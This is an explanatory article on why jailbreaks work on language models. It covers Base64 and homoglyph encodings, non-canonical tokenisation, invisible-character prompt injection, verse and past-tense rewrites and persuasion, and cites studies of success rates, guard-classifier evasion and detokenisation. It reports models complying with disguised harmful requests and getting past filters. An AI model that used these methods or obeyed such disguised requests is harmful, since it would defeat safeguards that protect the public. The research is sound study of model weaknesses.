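# Why some jailbreaks work on language models but would not fool a person, and what this shows about how models recognise meaning

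## How a language model reads a prompt and learns to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks give the model a reason to help, such as a role to play or a claim of authority. Others change the spelling, encoding or format of a request the model refuses in plain form, or add text that means nothing to a person, without giving any reason to help.

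A harmless sentence is enough to show how a model's reading differs from a person's. Here is a proverb in English, followed by the same proverb in Base64, a standard scheme for writing computer data in 64 printable characters:

> Many hands make light work.
>
> TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu

The second line looks like noise to a person, but it is the proverb written in Base64. Base64 takes text three characters at a time, treats them as 24 binary digits, and swaps each group of six digits for a character from a fixed table, so "Man" becomes "TWFu". Anyone with the table and some patience could decode the line, and capable models decode Base64 routinely. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude recovered the message from 86 of 87 texts that contained Base64 strings, and GPT and Gemini recovered it from all 87. With hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits, Claude recovered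 the message from 53 of 56 texts, and GPT and Gemini each recovered it from 55.

Reading such a string and refusing a harmful request inside it are separate skills. A model learns them at different stages of training, from very different amounts of text.

### From characters to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). To build the vocabulary, the method splits a large body of text into bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character), finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches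 a preset size. To cut a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. No step is random, so the same text always produces the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenisation.

The tokeniser of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, cuts "penguin" into *p* and *enguin* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, *Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025), where no reader would divide it. The merges depend on how often letter sequences occur, not on syllables or roots, so odd cuts are common. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into *T* and *hing*, although its vocabulary also contains *Th* and *ing* (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). Llama 3's vocabulary also allows *peng* and *uin*, but its tokeniser never produces that split.

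The model then receives two numbers, with no record of the word's seven letters. Models learn a good deal about spelling, but only from patterns across many texts. Replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а, which a reader would barely notice, can give a word entirely different tokens.

### Layers, attention and the chat template

The model converts each token number into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. A token has the same starting vector wherever it appears (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). Tokens with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors. For example, the vector for "apple" is closer to the one for "pear" than to the one for "ballet" (Science News, *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*).

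The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in most large models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, the layer computes, in turn:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

Attention lets a position collect information from its own vector and from the vectors before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes that position's vector separately. The vectors produced by these steps are the model's activations, and most research on the inside of a model involves measuring or altering them. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

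Attention lets each token's vector draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for *p* in "penguin" cannot reflect the *enguin* that follows, and the vectors for a request's opening words cannot reflect how the request ends. The activations can draw on the whole request only at or after its end.

Chat software places the user's text in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The user never types these tokens, and they are the same for every request. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of them, and by that point attention has had access to everything the user wrote. Arditi and colleagues therefore looked at the activations on the tokens that follow the user's text when they searched 13 open chat models for the source of refusals. In each model, they found a single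 direction in the activations that drives refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the tokens opening the assistant's turn carry a strong signal of whether the text is harmful. A simple linear classifier can detect this signal in models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, among others.

The model never has to produce a plain version of the prompt and check it during this process. If the prompt is in Base64, any decoding, full or partial, happens inside the same layers that are already preparing a reply. Models that reason in text before they answer are a partial exception, because they may write out the decoded proverb, and the plain words then become input for everything they write afterwards.

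### Pretraining and safety training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. Few developers publish what this text contains, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full breakdown of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix. Web pages supply 76 percent of them, academic PDFs almost 14 percent and computer code about 7 percent. Most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent.

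A model trained on text this varied learns many things that nobody planned to teach it. Programmers use Base64 to embed images in web pages and to send email attachments, so samples of it appear in code and technical writing. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, suggested that large models pick up Base64 during pretraining and learn to directly follow instructions written in it.

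A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may continue a dangerous question by answering it. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, using some combination of example conversations, pairs of better and worse replies, and rewards for good answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse some requests.

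*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all of Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, which is less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Most of the post-training data had nothing to do with safety. For the example-conversation stage of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues list 2,268,468 prompts. Safety collections contribute 89,642 of them, just under 4 percent, while mathematics and science contribute 42 percent. The companies with the strongest models do not publish such counts and may well devote a larger share to safety. Some gap between the amount of pretraining and safety training still seems hard to avoid, because nobody can write refusals for every form of text on the internet.

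In outline, developers in the example stage pair a harmful request with a refusal, and training shifts the model's parameters so that the refusal becomes more probable after that request. Current models largely behave as if they followed a procedure such as "decode the message, work out what the user wants, decline if it is dangerous", although nobody gives them one. They refuse many requests that no trainer ever wrote down. But which new requests a model refuses depends on which activations the training examples linked to refusal. If a Base64 request has produced activations much like those of the English original by the time the reply begins, the refusal should carry over. If the activations differ in the respects that matter for refusing, the model can decode the request correctly and still have no learned tendency to decline it.

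Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. They proposed that this was probably why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of 2023, would answer requests in Base64 that they refused in English. They had to infer this because neither company had published its safety-training data.

Safety training also leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. The computer scientist Sameer Singh told Science News, "You're just changing the way it expresses things."

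### Guard classifiers

Many products supplement the model's own refusals with a guard classifier, a separate model or component that screens the prompt, the reply or both. Two widely used ones, Llama Guard and WildGuard, are language models themselves. As Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unread or Unenforced?*, the guard receives the prompt inside a fixed template and predicts the next token. It blocks the prompt if the label "unsafe" scores higher than "safe".

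A guard of this type therefore has its own tokeniser, pretraining corpus and safety examples, and it can fail for the same reasons as the model it protects. Zhang and colleagues point out that an encoded request can get past a guard for two reasons. The harmful content may never have appeared in the guard's activations, or it may have appeared and the guard returned "safe" anyway. Block rates don't distinguish these cases, but more training on verdicts can help only in the second.

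Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, represent a model and its safety filters as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where the prompt P passes through an input filter, then the model, then an output filter. The output filter has an advantage against disguised requests because the model may answer them in plain language. The team tested ten jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests and found that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. Any particular product may detect fewer, since it is unlikely to run all the filters in the study. The team also thought the filters could better balance catching attacks with allowing harmless requests. Still, a jailbreak that works on a model alone may well fail on a product that adds filters.

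### How researchers count a success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate. In the notation of Xin and colleagues, a judge looks at the harmful goal G and the model's reply to the prompt P, and returns 1 if the reply fulfils the goal and 0 if it does not:

Attack success rate = (number of goals for which Judge(G, LLM(P)) = 1) ÷ (number of harmful goals tried)

The judge is almost always a program, because a single study can produce thousands of replies.

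Early judges searched the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a success. The resulting errors matter especially for jailbreaks that change a request's form, because the model may not understand the request. If a model misreads a request in Morse code and replies with advice about gardening, a phrase-matching judge would score this comprehension failure as a successful jailbreak, even though the model neither refused nor complied. Wei and colleagues kept a separate label, "unclear", for replies that showed no understanding of the prompt or missed its topic. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. A keyword judge agreed with the experts' majority 62 percent of the time and counted 53 percent of the failed attacks as successes. GPT-4, prompted to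 act as judge, agreed 92 percent of the time and counted 5 percent of the failed attacks as successes.

Newer judges assess the content of a reply, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes several ways they do this. The benchmark HarmBench comes with a classifier trained to recognise specified harmful behaviours, JailbreakBench uses a general chat model to grade replies, and StrongREJECT gives its chat model a structured rubric. The choice of threshold alone can change the result. In *Snare* (2026), GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. A reply that contains prohibited material but only partly answers the request gets a 4, so it counts as a failed attack.

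*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. The HarmBench classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three chat models seldom flagged a harmless reply but missed 35 to 94 percent of the harmful ones. When Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply without changing the rest, these three judges reversed a correct verdict in 39 to 88 percent of cases. All three were small open models, and GPT-4 agrees with experts much more closely, which suggests that strong judges are less erratic. The added refusal also misled a human annotator twice in an audit of 80 altered replies.

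As a partial remedy, Gao proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. For the HarmBench classifier that share is 0.835, so a reported 60 percent becomes about 50. The correction suits data like Gao's, where nearly half of the replies were harmful, much better than it suits results from a well-defended model. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16 percent of the harmless replies. If a model complied with 5 out of 100 harmful requests, that error rate would add about 15 false successes to the 5 real ones. Plain refusals are probably easier to score than the mixed replies in Gao's set, so the true excess should be smaller, but a reported success rate of a few percent is unreliable unless someone has read the replies.

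## Changing how a request looks versus persuading the reader

A persuasion-based jailbreak offers a reason, role, authority or story meant to make compliance seem right. A form-based jailbreak changes how the request is written without giving the reader a new reason to grant it.

We can distinguish a change in form from persuasion by asking whether a person who can read the message and follows the same policy as the model would be more willing to help with the rewritten request than with the plain one. If so, the rewrite has supplied a reason or changed what the request asks for. If not, it has changed only the form.

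Take a pub quiz. The helper who holds the answer sheet must not give out answers before the quiz ends. An hour before the start, a contestant asks, "What is the answer to the final question?" The contestant could rewrite that question in many ways:

| Rewrite | Likely response from the helper | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| False authority: "The organiser sent me to check the answers" | Might answer, if the claim is believable | Persuasion-based |
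| Role-play: "Let's act a scene where you tell contestants everything" | Might play along, but would probably keep the real answer back | Persuasion-based |
| Random capitals | Refuses as before | Form-based |
| Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic а for a Latin a | Refuses, probably without noticing the change | Form-based |
| A cipher | Refuses after decoding it; cannot judge it without the key | Form-based, for a reader with the key |
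| Translation | Refuses, if the helper knows the language | Form-based |
| Past tense: "What was the answer to the final question?" | Might think the contestant means last week's quiz | Unclear |
| Verse | Refuses a plain rhyme, but might miss a question inside a metaphor | Depends on the poem |
| Nonsense added at the end | Refuses, perhaps puzzled | Form-based |

False authority is the clearest case of persuasion, because the helper ought to answer if the claim is true. Role-play is harder to place. Most helpers would refuse with or without the scene, so their behaviour alone would suggest that the scene only changes how the request looks. But role-play still counts as persuasion, because the scene offers a reason, however weak, to think that the rule does not apply. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into three levels by how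 they treat the model. Attacks with nonsense strings or rare languages, at the bottom, treat it as an algorithm. Role-play, in the middle, treats it as a follower of instructions, and persuasion, at the top, treats it as a human-like communicator.

Writing a request in capitals can help persuade the reader or merely change how the request looks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups requests written in capitals with false claims of administrator access, since capitals can imitate an urgent command. It groups misspellings and look-alike letters with encodings. Capitals scattered at random don't imitate a command, so they belong with the misspellings.

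A helper without the key to a cipher cannot apply the quiz rule, so the test has to let the helper decode the message first. Decoding it might make the helper more suspicious, since honest contestants seldom write in code, but that would not give the helper a reason to answer. It also gives the helper some advantage over a model that replies at once, because the model has no decoded copy to judge.

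Changing the tense or using verse raises a different problem, because it can alter the request itself. A helper who answers the past-tense question with one of last week's answers has followed the rule, since those answers are no longer secret. A poem that asks what jewel lies in the last locked box may leave the helper unsure whether anyone has asked for an answer. How to classify a past-tense or verse jailbreak therefore depends on the particular rewrite.

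This division sorts jailbreaks by what the attacker does to the message. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) instead sorts them by the weakness in training that each one exploits. One such weakness is competing objectives, where training to help conflicts with training to refuse.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

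In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare kettles, and one shop's page contains invisible text telling AI models to recommend that shop's kettle. Here the user is the victim. The model's mistake is following instructions from a web page, since recommending a kettle doesn't itself break any safety rule.

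People often confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, discusses a study in which the user writes the harmful request as a poem, which is a jailbreak in the sense used here. An attacker can also combine the two methods, for example by hiding a Base64-encoded instruction on a web page.

### Classic persuasion, tried on models

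Zeng and colleagues ran an early large test of persuasion on chat models. They collected 40 techniques from social science, including logical appeals, flattery and threats, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with each one. They tried 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests on a standard GPT-3.5, which blocked the plain versions. Logical appeals and endorsements from an authority worked more than 60 percent of the time in some categories of harm, while threats generally did worse.

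In a second experiment, they made up to ten passes through all 40 techniques for each of 50 requests, stopping at the first success. They succeeded on 92 percent of the requests with Llama 2 and GPT-4, and on 94 percent with GPT-3.5. They had no success with Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three passes. A request could go through 400 rewrites before it counted as a failure, so the high figures show what a persistent user could get from those models but are a poor guide to how often one argument works. Some rewrites also asked for less, such as one in the paper that requests only a high-level description, which a model might provide more readily regardless of the argument used.

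Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Call Me A Jerk* by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control that was otherwise almost the same. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each persuasive prompt used one of seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. In one, the user says that Andrew Ng, "a world-famous AI developer", gave an assurance that the model would help. The control replaces Ng with Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI. Across the whole study, persuasion raised compliance from 33 to 72 percent.

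In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason before answering. They asked for help making six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3 percent in the controls to 51.3 percent with persuasion.

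| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Insult request, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Drug requests, three reasoning models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | More effort on the model's behalf | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
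| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | News that many others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

For the 2026 study, the team chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35 percent baseline can't be generalised to all dangerous requests. The rates also include partial compliance, in which a model names chemicals but withholds details such as quantities or temperatures. The increase is still well supported, because it appeared in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle and was statistically significant in 19 of them.

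Compliance in the control conversations also varied, from 19 to 57 percent, although the models and substances were the same throughout. It was 47 percent for the bare question, which served as the control for commitment. The authority, liking and unity controls put a short scene or introduction around that question, and compliance was 25 percent or lower. Wording that was not meant to persuade therefore changed the rate by more than most of the principles did. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the principles.

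The paired prompts still show that models respond to what a persuasive message means. "Andrew Ng" and "Jim Smith" are both ordinary names, so swapping them matters only if the model connects the first with expertise. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports a similar contrast from interviews with the team. Models were more likely to take an action when a survey of people recommended it, but a survey of AIs had no effect. Newer models sometimes spotted the tactics, and compliance then dropped sharply. To get round this, the researchers placed a time limit inside a long list of dull technical details. People respond to many of the same appeals, so persuasion is a useful contrast to changes of form that would not sway a person.

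### Requests in the past tense

The past-tense jailbreak rewords a request as a question about the past, so "How do people make soap?" becomes "How did people make soap?" *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested it on 100 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, and the attack succeeded if GPT-4 judged at least one reply unsafe. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 1 percent for direct requests, 57 percent with one past-tense attempt, and 88 percent with up to 20. With up to 20 attempts, the rate also rose from 0 to 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27 percent for Llama 3 8B.

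The measured success rates depended heavily on the choice of judge. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, the rate was 65 percent for GPT-4o and 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase appears with either judge, but its size is uncertain.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with requests in the future tense, which worked less well. The success rate was 61 percent on GPT-4o and only 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggested that the models' safety training might have contained more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or that the models might have treated questions about the past as history and therefore more benign. A careful person could also consider a question about the past more benign, at least until asked for working instructions.

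OpenAI's early reasoning models provide some evidence for the second explanation. Past-tense requests succeeded 84 percent of the time against o1-mini and 78 percent against o1-preview. In successful cases, the summaries of the models' reasoning included the possibility that the request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it referred to the past. Many replies were less useful than the success rates suggest. Some gave general advice on how to write an article instead of the harmful article requested. The past tense also helped requests get past OpenAI's input filters, which blocked 78 percent of present-tense requests but only 27 percent of past-tense ones.

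A retraining experiment supports the explanation that examples were missing from training. The two researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations, and tested the model on the other 50. They also measured over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) on 100 borderline cases.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
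|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused harmful past-tense requests that were not among the training examples, so it could learn to refuse such requests once it had examples. The steep rise in over-refusal suggests that it also became less selective about what it refused. The borderline cases covered the same topics as the harmful requests, so they do not show whether the retrained model would still answer a real question about history.

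Past-tense jailbreaks partly change the form of a request and partly change what it asks for, and the published success rates do not separate the two effects. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, found that a simple program that only swapped the verbs worked substantially less well than full rewrites by a language model. The 2024 rewrites also changed more than verbs, since they could turn an order to write instructions into a question about what people once did.

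### Requests in verse

Verse can change a request even more. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems, each containing a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. Across all the models, 62 percent of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to every poem and GPT-5 nano to none.

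In their larger experiment, the team used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to turn 1,200 requests from a public safety benchmark into verse, then sent both the prose and verse versions to every model. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8 percent for prose to 43 percent for verse, but the increase varied widely between companies. It rose from 10 to 72 percent for DeepSeek's models, from 9 to 66 for Google's, from 2 to 9 for OpenAI's and from 2 to 5 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose.

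Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe replies to verse. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the metaphors. Their scoring could hide such failures, because they label a reply "safe" whether it is a refusal or a vague remark about what the poem describes. GPT-5 nano's low rate of unsafe replies may therefore reflect some comprehension failures as well as refusals. They also define "unsafe" broadly, including replies that merely go along with a harmful request.

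It is hard to say whether a person would treat the poems like the plain requests, because Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems for safety, a decision that *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* criticises. Their harmless sample describes a baker's oven and asks how to make a layered cake, and most people would reply with baking advice. They say the real poems' intent is also unambiguous and that each poem ends in an explicit instruction. A follow-up by a team with several of the same members, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. That team also used DeepSeek-R1 to put the benchmark into verse, and their published instructions show that they instructed it to mask the original request.

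Sorokoletova and colleagues then looked for the feature of verse that mattered, using Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. It gave unsafe replies to 10 percent of the prose requests and 47 percent of the poems. The researchers added or removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems that had succeeded, and adding rhyme made 7 of the 30 refused prose requests succeed. In those 7 cases, however, they had to replace openly harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and they attributed the change to the new words. When they moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed again. Substituting more neutral terms had no such consistent effect.

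The model reliably distinguished verse from prose. A simple classifier could identify the format 98.5 percent of the time from the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. The same patterns predicted whether the reply would be safe only about 66 percent of the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from unusual style combined with the loss of explicit vocabulary, and that no single device explains it.

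Models respond to more than alarming words when they refuse a request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful prose requests with and without such words. A Qwen model refused all of them, with or without the words. SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less reliably, refused 66 percent with the words and 59 percent without them, but only 12 percent of harmless requests that contained alarming words. The harmful requests were still fairly plain without those words. In a poem, a metaphor often replaces the familiar term, so the reader also has to work out the harmful meaning.

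Other literary styles also have large effects, but these attacks add a scholarly task. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in stories, theological disputes, bureaucratic prose and similar texts, then asked 31 models for interpretations that were meant to contain the same harmful content as a direct answer. The success rate rose from 4 percent for the plain requests to 55 percent for the rewrites. On the rewrites, it was 17 percent for Anthropic's models and about 42 percent for OpenAI's. Both companies' rates are well above their results on verse, although the studies tested different sets of models. The scholarly task may account for part of the difference by giving the model a respectable reason to answer, and to that extent the method is persuasion.

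## The same words in different tokens

A request in verse or in the past tense uses different words from the plain version. Other jailbreaks keep the words and change the tokens that reach the model. A person reading the screen might notice odd spelling, or nothing at all. Here is "penguin", which Llama 3's tokeniser normally cuts into *p* and *enguin*, after four such changes:

| Change | What a person sees | What the model receives |
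|---|---|---|
| None | penguin | *p* and *enguin* |
| Different token boundaries | penguin | Other tokens that spell the same word, such as *peng* and *uin* |
| Misspelling or random capitals | pengiun or pEnGuIn | Different pieces, because *enguin* no longer occurs in the text |
| Homoglyph | pеnguin, with a Cyrillic е | Different pieces, including the Cyrillic letter |
| Invisible character at the end | penguin | *p* and *enguin*, then one or more extra tokens |

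Moving the token boundaries doesn't change any characters in the text. Someone who runs the model can feed it the tokens *peng* and *uin* directly. A service that accepts only text, such as a chat app, splits the text into tokens itself, which blocks this method, as Geh and colleagues point out. The method therefore mostly concerns open models.

Anyone can change a word's tokens by misspelling it or capitalising letters at random. A tokeniser treats "E" and "e" as different characters, so it can't use the piece *enguin* for "pEnGuIn" and splits the word into other pieces, usually shorter ones.

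Homoglyphs are characters that look the same, or nearly so, but have different code points, the numbers that identify characters in the Unicode standard (*Data interference*, 2025). The Latin e is U+0065 and the Cyrillic е is U+0435. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how replacing characters with homoglyphs affected RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, when it was used to detect AI-written text. RoBERTa caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13 percent of the samples when 5 percent of the characters were replaced, and 41 percent when 20 percent were replaced. Replacing more than 20 percent made no further difference.

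Large chat models handle homoglyphs better than that detector does. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models can recognise many homoglyphs, though most failed on one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

Unicode also has characters with no visible shape. Variation selectors, for example, tell software which style of the preceding character to draw. "Hello World" looks the same with a string of them at the end, but the tokeniser turns them into extra tokens (*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, 2025).

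Invisible characters can spell out a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions this way and graded 8,308 replies from five leading models. OpenAI's models were better at decoding messages written in zero-width characters that stood for binary digits, while Anthropic's were better with Unicode tags, an invisible copy of the basic alphabet. The method is useful for prompt injection because the model receives text that the person never sees. With the other three changes, the person and the model read the same words.

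### Distance from the usual tokens

A tokenisation of a text is any sequence of tokens from the vocabulary that spells the text when joined together. The one the tokeniser normally produces is called canonical, and the rest are non-canonical. Each of the six gaps between the letters of "penguin" can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the word. Some of these are not valid tokenisations because they contain pieces that are not in the vocabulary, but the number of valid ones still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

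Geh and colleagues measure how far a tokenisation is from the canonical one by counting the tokens they would have to insert to get from one to the other. Deletions are free, so in effect:

distance = number of tokens in the new version that the canonical version does not have in the same place

Changing *p*, *enguin* to *peng*, *uin* takes two new tokens, so the distance is 2. Splitting the word into seven single letters gives a distance of 6, because *p* was already a token.

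The researchers first tested whether models still understood text tokenised at various distances from the canonical tokenisation. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, from the capital of France to the capital of the Brazilian state of Acre, and sampled 128 tokenisations at each distance. They used three small open models: Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance, so tokenisations close to the canonical one kept most of the meaning.

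The team then gave the same models a request for malicious software, using 16 tokenisations at each distance and collecting 32 replies to each. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives a high score only to a relevant answer, so a confused reply doesn't count as a success. The canonical version tended to score lowest, and scores generally rose with distance from it. Llama 3's scores rose and then fell, perhaps because the model was becoming less able to interpret the request, while OLMo 2's seemed to keep rising. The team tested only one request, so these results are suggestive at best.

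A larger test used three public sets of harmful requests. This time the team chose tokenisations that made a compliant answer more likely, so the results show what a determined attacker could achieve rather than the effect of a random split. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for the canonical and chosen tokenisations.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
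| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

The scores rose in all nine cases without any change to the text, although most remained well below 0.5. The same tokenisations also affected guard classifiers. Llama Guard passed 3 percent of the AdvBench requests as safe in canonical tokens and 16 percent in the selected ones, even though the team had chosen those tokens for their effect on the chat model. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, already passed 53 percent in canonical tokens and passed 63 percent in the selected ones.

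### How a model puts a word back together

Models can follow text that is split into unusual tokens because they reassemble words from the pieces, mostly in the early and middle layers. Researchers call this detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work from 2022.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in three steps. In the first two layers, attention carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. The MLPs then add a representation of the whole word to the vector at that position. A few layers later, that vector resembles the one the model would have if the word were a single token. The paper uses the term "inner lexicon" for the store of words that the model draws on.

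To test whether Llama 2 7B rebuilds words that have been split up, researchers took words it normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and cut them into pieces, such as *ca* and *ts*. At each layer, they checked which token in the vocabulary had the starting vector closest to the current vector for the last piece. If the model had rebuilt the word, that token should be *cats*. The closest token was the original word for more than 80 percent of the words at layer 15 of 32, and for 93 percent in at least one layer.

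Typing errors disrupted the process more than odd splits did, as one would expect, since they change the letters as well as the tokens. When the team swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the best layer matched the correctly spelled word only about 40 percent of the time, and 66 percent of the words matched in at least one layer.

Many ordinary words have no token of their own, so the team tested them differently. They took the vector from the last piece of such a word, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded for 77 percent of the words in at least one layer. For the other 23 percent, it may have no single representation of the whole word.

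*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve models rebuild words from their pieces by the same process. It starts in layer 1, where a few attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last piece, and the MLP combines the two. Most of the rebuilding happens in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. A single direction in the early activations predicts whether the model will rebuild a word. Given one word that the model rebuilds and one that it doesn't, both in natural text, this measure ranks the rebuilt word higher 97 percent of the time.

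The process works well enough for models to do useful work with text that is split into unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions and answer as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. When they split the prompts into tokens at random, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93 percent of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73 percent. When they split the prompts into single characters, the figures were 91, 79 and 62 percent. The models that scored highest on ordinary text also lost the least performance.

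Splitting the same text into different tokens sometimes helps a model. Llama-3.1-8B got 37 percent of a set of ten-digit sums right with its normal tokens, which group digits in threes from the left. It got 70 percent right with the digits grouped in threes from the right, as people group them with commas.

### Why refusals may carry over less well

Llama 3 can answer questions split into unusual tokens, but it also becomes more likely to answer harmful ones. This looks like the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed to explain Base64 jailbreaks. Geh and colleagues suggest that pretraining is large enough for the model to recognise the meaning of a text in many tokenisations, including ones it has never received, while the effects of the much smaller safety training may not extend far beyond the canonical tokens.

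The variety of the text probably matters as well as the amount. Web pages contain "penguin", "Penguin", "PENGUIN", "penguins" and many misspellings, which are made of different tokens but appear in similar sentences. A model predicts the next word better if it gives these forms similar vectors, so pretraining rewards this whatever the subject. Safety examples probably use mostly standard spelling, so they provide far less training on these variants.

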